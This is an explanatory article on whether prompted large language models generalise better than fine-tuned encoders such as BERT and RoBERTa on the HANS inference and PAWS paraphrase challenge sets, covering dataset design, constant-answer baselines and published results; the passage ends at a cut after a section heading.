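# Do larger instruction-tuned language models generalise better on inference and paraphrase tests when prompted?

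## What do HANS and PAWS test?

Natural language inference (NLI) and paraphrase identification are long-standing tests of how well computer systems handle meaning, and both use pairs of sentences. In NLI, the system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", contradicts "The judge received nothing from the actor", and is neutral towards "The actor paid the judge on a Friday". In paraphrase identification, the system decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "Flights to Florida from NYC", but it doesn't mean the same as "Flights from Florida to New York", even though those two use the same words.

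Models trained on large labelled datasets for inference and paraphrase score well on new pairs from the same datasets, but they often rely on a shortcut, a rule that predicts the training labels well without doing the task itself. The best-known shortcut treats shared words as a sign of shared meaning. HANS and PAWS, both published in 2019, are challenge sets designed so that this shortcut gives wrong answers.

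Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT family and Meta's LLaMA family reopened the question, because people usually give these models an instruction instead of training them on a dataset. The models may therefore never learn the dataset's shortcuts, and larger ones may rely on them less. Most published experiments used models released before 2025, so each result applies to a particular model and date. To interpret the results, readers need to know what the two datasets contain and what a useless model would score on them.

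### The source datasets, and two ways of using a model

The standard training set for NLI is the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, or MNLI. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten kinds of American English, including government reports, telephone calls and fiction. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. This gives roughly equal numbers of the three labels. The corpus has about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. Four more workers relabelled each pair in the development and test sets, and the final label was the one most workers chose. Individual labels agreed with the majority 88.7% of the time, so models should not be expected to get a perfect score. For example, given the premise "I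 am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", the majority chose neutral, but one annotator chose entailment.

The usual source for paraphrases is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of question pairs from the website Quora, each labelled as duplicate or not. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (2019) reports 404,290 labelled pairs. The non-duplicate pairs are mostly related questions, but few of these pairs have most of their words in common. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found only about 1,000 QQP pairs in which both questions use the same words, regardless of order, and 80% of those were paraphrases. Training on QQP therefore gives a model very little evidence that word order can change a question's meaning.

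Researchers apply language models to such tasks by fine-tuning or by prompting. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on labelled examples of one task and so changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers usually fine-tune an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, which is small by current standards, with a few hundred million weights at most. Prompting does not change the weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the test pair, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few solved cases, called in-context examples. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model that predicts text can produce a label. A pattern joins the premise and hypothesis into a question that ends in "Yes or No?", and the model's answer is whichever of "Yes" and "No" has the higher probability as the next word.

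The prompting experiments use two kinds of model. A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions. Developers often also train models on human preferences between answers, which is a separate step with its own effects.

### How HANS works

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI learn three heuristics, shortcuts based on sentence form that lead to the answer "entailment". HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) contains cases where each heuristic gives the right answer and cases where it doesn't.

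| Heuristic | The rule: answer "entailment" if... | Entailed pair | Non-entailed pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
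| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

The heuristics in HANS are nested, since every constituent of a premise is also a subsequence of it, and all the words in a subsequence appear in the premise. To keep the categories separate, McCoy and colleagues excluded from each heuristic's examples any that also fit a narrower heuristic. As a result, no lexical-overlap hypothesis in HANS is an unbroken run of words from its premise.

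A model would learn such rules from MNLI mostly because they usually give the right answer there. The training set holds 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so "entailment" is right for 89% of pairs with complete overlap. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule, so each is right about 95% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions to the overlap rule, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with a separate shortcut about negation and keep the overlap rule. Pairs with complete overlap make up only 0.6% of the training data, so getting every exception wrong barely lowers a model's training accuracy.

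The items in HANS come from templates. In one template, the premise is a noun, a preposition, a second noun and a verb, and the hypothesis is just the second noun and the verb. For example, "The lawyer by the actor ran" is paired with "The actor ran", which it does not entail. Each of the three heuristics has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. These 30 subcases have 1,000 items each, for a total of 30,000, and the premise entails the hypothesis in half of them.

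Templates also let McCoy and colleagues control for possible confounds. They chose a vocabulary in which any noun can plausibly do what any verb describes, so that no model can reject a hypothesis merely because it describes something implausible, such as a book reading a student. Where an item depends on the grammar of one verb, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant construction, so a model fine-tuned on MNLI has already been trained on examples of those uses.

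The HANS subcases test different abilities. On the lexical overlap items, a model has to keep track of who did what to whom through swapped subjects and objects, passives, conjunctions and relative clauses. Several subsequence items are sentences that people also misread, such as "The senators paid in the office danced", where "paid" looks like the main verb until the reader reaches "danced". The constituent items depend on the meaning of particular words. A clause must be true if it follows "certainly" or "remembered", but not if it follows "probably" or "said". Two models with the same average HANS score can therefore fail on different subcases.

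HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, where MNLI has three, because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart in the HANS sentences. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, though the wording suggests that only the judge helped. For a model that gives three-way answers, McCoy and colleagues took its top label and counted both contradiction and neutral as non-entailment.

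Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with the 92% that an earlier study found for the same population on MNLI. The HANS average includes only the 95 participants who answered every control question correctly and excludes the 105 who did not. Three trained linguists averaged 97%. A model that scores in the high seventies therefore matches careful crowdworkers in overall accuracy. But the crowdworkers' errors were spread evenly, with 75% right on entailed items and 77% on the rest, whereas BERT fine-tuned on MNLI followed the shortcut and answered "entailment" to nearly everything.

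### How PAWS works

PAWS stands for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling. Zhang and colleagues wanted pairs of natural sentences that share almost all their words, where only some of the pairs are paraphrases.

The main method in PAWS is word swapping. A program tags each word of a real sentence with its part of speech, and each name as a person, place or organisation. It then rearranges the words, putting each one only where the tag matches. "New York" can swap with "Florida", and "good" with "bad", so "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?". A language model scores the candidates for naturalness, and the program keeps the best one only if it scores nearly as well as the original. About 3% of candidates passed this stage.

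Annotators then accepted, corrected or rejected each generated sentence without seeing its source, and 88% were kept. Five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and the experiments use only the pairs on which at least four agreed. The discarded pairs are hard to judge, such as a question asking why 20th-century music differs so much from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. On the remaining pairs, individual raters agreed with the majority more than 95% of the time.

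On Wikipedia sentences, 88% of the swapped pairs were not paraphrases, so Zhang and colleagues added back-translation there. They machine-translated sentences into German and back into English, which tends to make changes such as moving a date from the end of a sentence to the start ("In 1953, the team also toured in Australia"). Raters judged 94.9% of these pairs to be paraphrases. The researchers also paired swapped and back-translated versions of the same sentence. If the swap had changed the meaning and the back-translation had kept it, the pair was added to the set as a non-paraphrase.

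They did not use back-translation on the Quora questions, because translation systems handled those badly and the labels were less lopsided to begin with. The result is two rather different datasets that papers sometimes both call "PAWS":

| Set | Source | Method | Training | Development | Test | Paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAWS-QQP | Quora questions | swapping only | 11,988 | 677 | none | 31.3% |
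| PAWS-Wiki | Wikipedia sentences | swapping and back-translation | 49,401 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 44.2% |

PAWS also includes 30,397 swapped Wikipedia pairs as extra training data, only 9.6% of which are paraphrases. For a model trained on QQP, the subject matter of PAWS-QQP is familiar but the relation between wording and meaning is different. In PAWS-Wiki, both are different.

PAWS-QQP has no test set, so researchers test on the 677 development pairs. With so few pairs, a score near 50% has a margin of roughly four percentage points either way from sampling error alone, so a difference of two or three points between two models means very little. HANS is far larger, but its 30,000 items come from only 30 subcases, so they provide less independent information than 30,000 unrelated items would.

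### Measures, and what a constant answer scores

Plain accuracy hides the thing these sets exist to expose, so it helps to have three more measures:

- *Balanced accuracy* = (accuracy on one label + accuracy on the other label) ÷ 2
- *Label gap* = accuracy on items the shortcut gets right − accuracy on items it gets wrong
- *Generalisation gap* = accuracy on the familiar test set − accuracy on the challenge set

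The word-overlap shortcut gets the non-entailed half of HANS wrong, and accuracy on that half is called non-entailment accuracy. Nearly every pair in PAWS has high word overlap, so the shortcut almost always answers "paraphrase", which is correct only for the pairs that are paraphrases.

A model that answers "entailment" to every HANS item scores 100% on the entailed items and 0% on the others. Its overall accuracy is 50% because half the items are entailed, its balanced accuracy is also 50%, and its label gap is 100 points. A model that tosses a coin also gets 50% overall, but it gets 50% on each label, so its label gap is zero. Accuracy by label therefore distinguishes a model that always follows the shortcut from one that guesses, while overall accuracy does not.

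The generalisation gap can mislead when the two datasets have different numbers of labels. A model that always answers "entailment" is right about a third of the time on three-way MNLI and half the time on two-way HANS. Its gap is around minus 17 points, which wrongly suggests that it generalises well. A fair comparison needs the same number of labels on both sides, which Mosbach and colleagues achieve by dropping the neutral pairs from MNLI.

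PAWS-QQP is harder to read than HANS because its labels are uneven. Zhang and colleagues give the share of paraphrases, 31.3%, only for all 12,665 pairs, and the 677 that matter turn out to differ a little. The evidence is in Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, who trained a bag-of-words model on QQP and tested it on this set. It scored 28.21% accuracy and an F1 of 44.01. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "paraphrase" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true paraphrases that the model finds). A model that always answers "paraphrase" has recall 1 and precision equal to the share of paraphrases p, so its accuracy is p and its F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p). With 191 paraphrases among 677 pairs, p is 28.21% and F1 is 44.01, which matches both figures to the last digit. (Chen and colleagues give the size of the set as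 667, but no whole number of correct answers out of 667 yields 28.21%.)

The constant answers therefore score as follows, in per cent:

| Test set | Always "entailment" or "paraphrase" | Always "non-entailment" or "not paraphrase" | Balanced accuracy of either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HANS, 30,000 items | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| PAWS-QQP, the 677 development pairs | 28.2 | 71.8 | 50.0 |
| PAWS-QQP, all 12,665 pairs | 31.3 | 68.7 | 50.0 |
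| PAWS-Wiki, all 65,401 pairs | 44.2 | 55.8 | 50.0 |

On PAWS-QQP, a model that always answers "paraphrase" scores 28.2%, and one that always answers "not paraphrase" scores 71.8%, so any accuracy has to be compared with both. Encoders fine-tuned on QQP typically score in the low thirties, close to the first baseline. A score of 70% may reflect a real improvement over those encoders, but it is slightly below the second baseline. A new prompt or a larger model can raise accuracy on this set just by producing "not paraphrase" more often, without handling word order any better.

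Accuracy on the 677 pairs is 0.282 times the accuracy on paraphrases plus 0.718 times the accuracy on non-paraphrases, so very different results can give the same overall figure. An accuracy of 71.8% could come from 0% on paraphrases and 100% on non-paraphrases, for a balanced accuracy of 50%, or from 100% on paraphrases and 61% on non-paraphrases, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2022) lists an accuracy of exactly 71.8% on PAWS-QQP for a DeBERTa encoder further trained on some PAWS data. The match with the share of non-paraphrases may be a coincidence, but there is no way to tell without accuracies for each label.

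### "Out of distribution" for a model that was only prompted

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) distinguishes between generalising to new examples from the training distribution and generalising "out of distribution", to examples from a different one. The distinction is clear for BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, where the MNLI development set is in distribution and HANS is out of distribution. A GPT or LLaMA model not fine-tuned on MNLI has no such reference point, and papers use "out of distribution" for these models in two senses that are easy to confuse.

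One sense of generalisation compares the test items with the examples in the prompt. Mosbach and colleagues put 16 solved examples from MNLI or RTE (an older, smaller entailment dataset) in the prompt and tested on the lexical overlap part of HANS. For paraphrases, they took the examples from QQP and tested on PAWS-QQP. In both cases, the test items used a different kind of sentence for the same task. This comparison is well defined whatever the model read during training, but it can't be made for zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples.

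The other sense compares the test items with everything the model was trained on. Outsiders often have to guess at this, because many developers do not publish their training data. HANS and PAWS have been public since 2019, and PAWS comes with tens of thousands of labelled training pairs. Some instruction-tuning collections also include paraphrase and inference datasets. A zero-shot test on PAWS may therefore test a particular model on familiar material.

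Training on examples like those in HANS and PAWS changes scores a great deal. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like items, none of them in HANS itself, to the MNLI training data, and BERT then scored 100% on both labels of HANS. Zhang and colleagues report that adding the PAWS-QQP training pairs to QQP raised BERT's score on the development pairs from 33.5% to 85.0%. Some of what BERT learned from the HANS-like items carried over to sentence types missing from its training, and some did not. When the training data included all the non-entailed passive items but none of the entailed ones, BERT scored 0% on the entailed passives, apparently because it had learned that passives are never entailed. A high HANS score from a prompted model could reflect a better grasp of sentence structure or earlier exposure to the templates, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

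The generalisation gap is also less meaningful when models are prompted. An encoder fine-tuned on MNLI is familiar with it from training, but a zero-shot model may be no more familiar with MNLI than with HANS. If so, the gap between its two scores partly measures the difference in difficulty between the tests. Crowdworkers, who had trained on neither, show a gap of 16 points.

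## Do prompted GPT models generalise better than fine-tuned encoders?

In the main comparison, published in 2022, GPT-3 did far better on PAWS than encoders fine-tuned on QQP. On HANS, GPT-3 scored above BERT but slightly below RoBERTa, and no prompted model beat both until GPT-4o did in a 2025 test. The apparent size of the advantage depends heavily on the encoder, because encoder scores on these sets vary with model size, training length and sometimes chance.

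### BERT and the luck of the training run

In the original HANS experiments, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base (110 million parameters) on MNLI, and it scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On the entailed half of HANS, it got 95% of the lexical overlap items right, 99% of the subsequence items and 98% of the constituent items. On the non-entailed half, it got 16%, 4% and 16% right, respectively. Its accuracy averaged 97% on entailed items and 12% on non-entailed items, a label gap of 85 points.

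The 12% came from a few sentence types. BERT got 39% right on conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" paired with "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the subject and object swapped places. Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time and almost never rejected "The lawyer danced".

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues measured how much such figures depend on chance. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times from the same pre-trained weights, changing only the random starting weights of the classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of its labels on average.

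On the non-entailed lexical overlap items, the same 100 models scored between 5% and 55%, with a mean of 28%. On swapped subjects and objects alone, they scored between 0% and 66%. Scores varied less on the other non-entailed items because every run did badly, with 1% to 14% on the subsequence items and 3% to 24% on the constituent items. No run got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right. Chance differences between runs can therefore give a model some sensitivity to who did what to whom, but none of the 100 runs came close to solving the set.

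A prompted model's 20-point lead over a single BERT run on the non-entailed lexical overlap items could disappear with a different random seed, and the MNLI score can't be used to predict this. Overall HANS accuracy is steadier because those items make up only a sixth of the set, and their 50-point range moves the total by about eight points.

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) replicated this behaviour. Over ten runs, BERT-base averaged 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, and it labelled 94.7% of the HANS items "entailment". Because exactly half of HANS is entailed, it must have been right on about 97% of the entailed items and 7% of the rest. The 100 earlier runs averaged about 57% on HANS as a whole. The five-point difference is probably too large for luck alone. The paper lists a training set of 297,000 pairs, about three quarters of MNLI, which may be part of the reason.

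### Larger and later encoders do better on HANS

BERT-base dates from 2018 and is a weak opponent. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, compared it with BERT-large (340 million parameters) and with two sizes of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but learned from about ten times as much text. They fine-tuned each model for up to 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, where three or four are usual. The figures are averages over five runs, in per cent:

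| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

A larger model, more pre-training text and longer fine-tuning all improved accuracy on HANS. BERT-base's MNLI accuracy stopped rising after about three epochs, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Researchers who stop training when MNLI accuracy levels off, as is normal, therefore end up with a model that relies on the shortcut more than necessary. RoBERTa-large's 77.1% on HANS means it got at least 54% of the non-entailed items right, even if it got every entailed item right. BERT-base got between 7% and 15% of the non-entailed items right in the experiments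 with ordinary training.

Tu and colleagues traced these gains to rare exceptions in the training data. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, evidently with a stricter method). Tu and colleagues then ranked the non-entailed training pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most overlap first. With 6.4% removed in this order, most of the pre-trained models fell to roughly chance on HANS, though RoBERTa-large tolerated slightly more removals than the others. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm. The better encoders were learning more from a few counterexamples, and without them they fell back on the shortcut.

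Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, carried out a wider survey. They fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, including DeBERTa-v3, an encoder newer than RoBERTa, and several larger models that are not encoders. For each challenge set, they took the models that scored at least 85% on their familiar test set and reported the best result:

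| Challenge set | What it contains | Best accuracy (%) | Drop from the familiar test set (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HANS, lexical overlap | see the previous section | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| HANS, subsequence | see the previous section | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| HANS, constituent | see the previous section | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| Breaking NLI | pairs that differ by a word or phrase | 97.9 | −6.7 |
| SNLI-hard | pairs that are hard to label from the hypothesis alone | 85.5 | 6.6 |
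| SNLI CAD | pairs that people edited slightly to change the label | 82.9 | 9.2 |
| ANLI, third round | pairs that people wrote to fool a model | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| PAWS-QQP | see the previous section | 50.9 | 42.2 |

The best fine-tuned models now do well on the lexical overlap part of HANS. DeBERTa-v3-base, which has only 184 million parameters, scored 98.5% on it after fine-tuning on MNLI. A model therefore needs neither a prompt nor a very large size to handle the swapped subjects and passives that BERT got wrong. The subsequence and constituent parts remain hard, with the best results near 70%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

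Gupta and colleagues also list 98.9% for HANS as a whole, but that figure repeats the lexical overlap result and can't be the average of the three parts. The best scores on the three parts average 80.1%, and they come from different models, so no model in this comparison can have scored above about 80% on the full set.

Another experiment in the survey suggests that the problem lies more in the training data than in fine-tuning itself. Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters, on WANLI, a newer inference dataset that they consider higher in quality than MNLI. The model scored 78.3% on WANLI's test set, and its score did not drop sharply on any of the three parts of HANS.

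### On PAWS, encoders barely improve

The PAWS results are much worse. BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 33.5% on PAWS-QQP in the original paper, and *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports 32.2%. Chen and colleagues obtained an accuracy of 32.94% and an F1 of 42.68. With 191 paraphrases among 677 pairs, those scores are only possible if BERT classified 169 paraphrases and 54 non-paraphrases correctly, which is 88% of the paraphrases and 11% of the non-paraphrases.

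BERT answered "paraphrase" for about 89% of the pairs, whether or not they were paraphrases. Its balanced accuracy was 49.8%, no better than chance. It also failed to distinguish paraphrases from non-paraphrases when Chen and colleagues compared each PAWS pair with a sentence paired with itself. BERT gave the PAWS pair the higher paraphrase score in 42% of cases when it was a true paraphrase and in 43% when it was not.

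Larger encoders did little to change this. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, no encoder averaged more than 42.6% on PAWS-QQP, and a BERT-base with no pre-training did as well as BERT-large. RoBERTa-large's scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. A model could even rise from 33% to 40% by randomly answering "not paraphrase" more often. The best fine-tuned model in Gupta and colleagues' survey reached 50.9%, 21 points below the score for always answering "not paraphrase".

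Tu and colleagues offer two reasons why encoders improve on HANS but not on PAWS. First, QQP has fewer exceptions than MNLI, with only 247 non-paraphrase pairs that contain the same words. Second, the PAWS pairs are harder to learn from. Models trained directly on HANS all quickly reached 100%, because its sentences come from a few templates and average nine words. On PAWS-QQP, whose sentences average 21 words, the models struggled to reach about 90% even with all 11,990 training pairs. A handful of exceptions may therefore be enough for a model to learn one template, but is unlikely to teach it all the ways word order can affect the meaning of an ordinary question.

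### GPT-3 with sixteen examples

The best-known direct comparison comes from *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022). Its "GPT-3" is code-davinci-002, a later member of the GPT-3 family, chosen because it was the most accurate on most datasets in preliminary tests. The prompt contained 16 solved examples, drawn at random from the MNLI training set for the HANS test and from the QQP training set for the PAWS test, with none from HANS or PAWS themselves. The encoders were trained on all of MNLI or QQP. Their scores are identical to Tu and colleagues' figures for the large models, so the comparison is with encoders that had benefited from long fine-tuning.

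| | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3, 16 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 86.2 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| HANS | 71.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| Generalisation gap | 14.8 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 89.0 | 83.5 |
| PAWS-QQP | 40.1 | 39.5 | 73.7 |
| Generalisation gap | 51.2 | 49.5 | 9.8 |

Si and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting is more robust than fine-tuning, mainly because its gaps are smaller. That conclusion is too strong for HANS, where RoBERTa-large beat GPT-3 by 1.8 points. This lead is close to RoBERTa's standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs, so the two are best regarded as level. GPT-3's gap is 9.7 points smaller than RoBERTa's only because its MNLI score is 11.5 points lower. GPT-3's gap is also 12.5 points smaller than BERT-large's, with 8.6 points coming from a lower MNLI score and 3.9 from a higher HANS score. Someone who chose this GPT-3 over RoBERTa-large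 for inference would have lost a good deal of accuracy on ordinary pairs and gained nothing on HANS overall.

On PAWS, GPT-3's gap is 39.7 points smaller than RoBERTa's, and 34.2 of those points come from higher accuracy on the challenge set, PAWS-QQP. However, Si and colleagues compare GPT-3 only with the encoders, which score lower than always answering "not paraphrase". That baseline gets 71.8% on the 677 development pairs. GPT-3's 73.7% is 1.9 points higher, which is within the sampling error for a set of this size.

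What GPT-3 actually did on PAWS depends on how its correct answers were divided between the labels. Two extreme cases fit an accuracy of 73.7%:

- If GPT-3 got every non-paraphrase right, it got only 7% of the paraphrases right, for a balanced accuracy of 53%. It would have been saying "not paraphrase" to nearly everything.
- If it got every paraphrase right, it got 63% of the non-paraphrases right, for a balanced accuracy of 82%. That would be a real ability to tell when a change of word order matters.

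In both cases, GPT-3 was right on at least 63% of the non-paraphrases, compared with 11% for the BERT model that Chen and colleagues tested. So GPT-3 was clearly not following the rule that shared words mean shared meaning. Overall accuracy can't settle whether it had something better in place of that rule, but there is some evidence that it did. The same model scored 80.5% with only four examples in the prompt, which is more than it could get by always giving the same answer.

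### Where GPT-3 still followed the shortcut

For HANS, Si and colleagues report the accuracy on each label. The table shows their figures and the averages of the 100 BERT-base runs, in per cent.

| Heuristic | BERT-base, entailed | BERT-base, non-entailed | GPT-3, entailed | GPT-3, non-entailed | GPT-3's label gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | 96 | 28 | 87.9 | 96.9 | −9.0 |
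| Subsequence | 99 | 5 | 84.0 | 53.7 | 30.3 |
| Constituent | 99 | 13 | 87.2 | 42.2 | 45.0 |
| Average | 98 | 15 | 86.4 | 64.3 | 22.1 |

GPT-3's average label gap is 22 points, against 83 for BERT-base. RoBERTa-large is a closer comparison because its overall accuracy is about the same as GPT-3's. If RoBERTa-large got about 98% of the entailed items right, as BERT-base did, then its 77.1% overall accuracy implies about 56% on the non-entailed items and a label gap of about 42 points. On that assumption, GPT-3 relied on the shortcut about half as much as RoBERTa-large, but made more mistakes on pairs where the shortcut works. The smaller label gap is a better argument for the prompted model than the generalisation gap, although it rests on an estimate for RoBERTa-large.

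The average combines three very different results. On lexical overlap, GPT-3 shows no sign of the shortcut, and its errors lean slightly towards rejecting entailed pairs. It could evidently keep track of who did what to whom when the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words.

GPT-3 did much worse when the hypothesis was an unbroken piece of the premise. On the non-entailed subsequence items, such as "The managers near the scientist shouted" paired with "The scientist shouted", it was right 53.7% of the time, not much better than chance. On the non-entailed constituent items, it was right only 42.2% of the time, so it accepted most of the false conclusions. One such pair is "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker", where the tourists' claim may be false. BERT-base was far worse on both kinds of item, but GPT-3 also tended to treat a clause copied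 whole from the premise as true.

Lexical overlap is the easiest part of HANS for fine-tuned models too. Averaged over the two labels, GPT-3 scored 92% on lexical overlap, 69% on the subsequence part and 65% on the constituent part. The best fine-tuned models in Gupta and colleagues' survey scored 99%, 70% and 71%. GPT-3 was behind the best fine-tuned model on every part, though only narrowly on the subsequence part. No single fine-tuned model had the best score on all three parts.

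GPT-3 can't have learned its strengths or faults on HANS from the prompt. Only about 0.6% of MNLI training pairs have complete word overlap, so roughly nine out of ten random prompts of 16 pairs contain no such pair. For QQP, about 96% of random prompts contain no pair of questions made of the same words. A typical prompt therefore contains no examples of the shortcut in its pure form and no exceptions to it, whereas an encoder sees thousands of supporting cases repeatedly during training. Si and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's remaining bias comes from pre-training, but they don't explain why it affects some heuristics and not others. GPT-3's good results must also come from earlier training, which may have included the published test sets.

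The design of the tests also favours prompted models. HANS and PAWS target weaknesses that come from training on MNLI and QQP, and a prompted model may have other weaknesses that they don't test. A fairer test would look for each model's own weaknesses, but there is no agreed way to do that.

Si and colleagues also compared the models on AdvGLUE, another challenge set. Its makers used automatic attacks to alter items from standard datasets, then had people filter the results. Si and colleagues again took the examples in GPT-3's prompt from the unaltered training data.

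| | MNLI items, original | MNLI items, altered | QQP items, original | QQP items, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 89.8 | 45.2 | 92.0 | 57.1 |
| DeBERTa | 90.9 | 55.5 | 92.3 | 60.4 |
| GPT-3 | 78.1 | 56.4 | 83.5 | 66.7 |

GPT-3 had the highest accuracy on the altered items for both tasks. On inference, it led RoBERTa by 11 points but DeBERTa by less than one point, and the alterations lowered its accuracy by about 22 points. As with HANS, much of the apparent advantage of prompting on inference disappears when GPT-3 is compared with a better encoder. More of the advantage remains on paraphrase, where GPT-3 led DeBERTa by six points.

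### GPT-4o on HANS

Min and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, released in 2024, using a single zero-shot prompt template and setting the model to always pick its most probable answer. It scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. They compare this with results from two other studies of the older GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which scored 89% on MNLI in one and 75% on HANS in the other.

The GPT-4o result is stronger than GPT-3's in two ways. Its 82% on HANS is higher than RoBERTa-large's 77.1% and slightly higher than the ceiling of about 80% for the models in Gupta and colleagues' survey. It also did well on ordinary pairs, scoring 91% on MNLI, which is at least as good as the encoders manage after training on that dataset. Even if all of GPT-4o's HANS errors were on non-entailed items, it got at least 64% of those items right. That matches GPT-3's average on them, and GPT-4o was given no examples.

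Another part of the same experiment gives reason for caution about small differences on HANS. Min and colleagues added an Abstract Meaning Representation of each sentence to the prompt, which is a graph of the events in the sentence and who took part in them. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. The researchers found that the graphs exaggerated small differences in wording and pushed GPT-4o towards "non-entailment" on both datasets. This raises the score on HANS, where the sentences in each pair look alike and the shortcut answer is "entailment". A five-point gain on HANS can therefore come from a greater tendency to answer "non-entailment" rather than from better reasoning about meaning, and GPT-4o's lead over the best fine-tuned models is less than five points.

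Prompting doesn't guarantee better generalisation. Gupta and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, an open base model with seven billion parameters, a few examples from MNLI and tested it on HANS. It scored 50.0% on each of the three parts, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer. With examples from QQP, it scored 30.3% on PAWS-QQP, about the same as the fine-tuned BERT models. Mistral-7B also did poorly on the ordinary tasks, with 47% on MNLI and 41% on QQP, so the prompt most likely never got it to do the tasks properly.

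## Does the advantage come from prompting or from model size?

Most comparisons that favour prompting change several things at once. In Si and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters and RoBERTa-large about 350 million, a 500-fold difference. GPT-3 was also trained on far more text and given far fewer labelled examples. Any of these differences could explain why GPT-3 did better on PAWS.

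To separate the effects of prompting and model size, researchers have to prompt and fine-tune the same model. Experiments that do this suggest that most of the advantage over encoders comes from the model. Prompting itself gave no advantage on HANS for base models of up to 30 billion parameters, but it helped two recent commercial models on other hard inference tests.

### The argument for leaving the weights alone

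Fine-tuning reinforces any pattern that predicts the training labels, including shortcuts. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, explain that a zero-shot model can't learn a dataset's quirks because it gets no labelled examples from that dataset. For example, the word "cat" is a sign of contradiction in SNLI, an inference dataset based on image captions, but a model that never trains on an SNLI pair containing "cat" can't learn this. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, add that a prompted model keeps its general language ability, which fine-tuning may partly overwrite.

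The argument is plausible but limited. It only covers shortcuts a model would learn from the labelled dataset, and the model may already have learned similar ones from ordinary text. It also requires that the model can do the task without training, which many base models can't. It applies much more strongly to fine-tuning on 390,000 examples than to fine-tuning on 16, because so few examples contain little evidence for any shortcut.

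### The same models and the same sixteen examples

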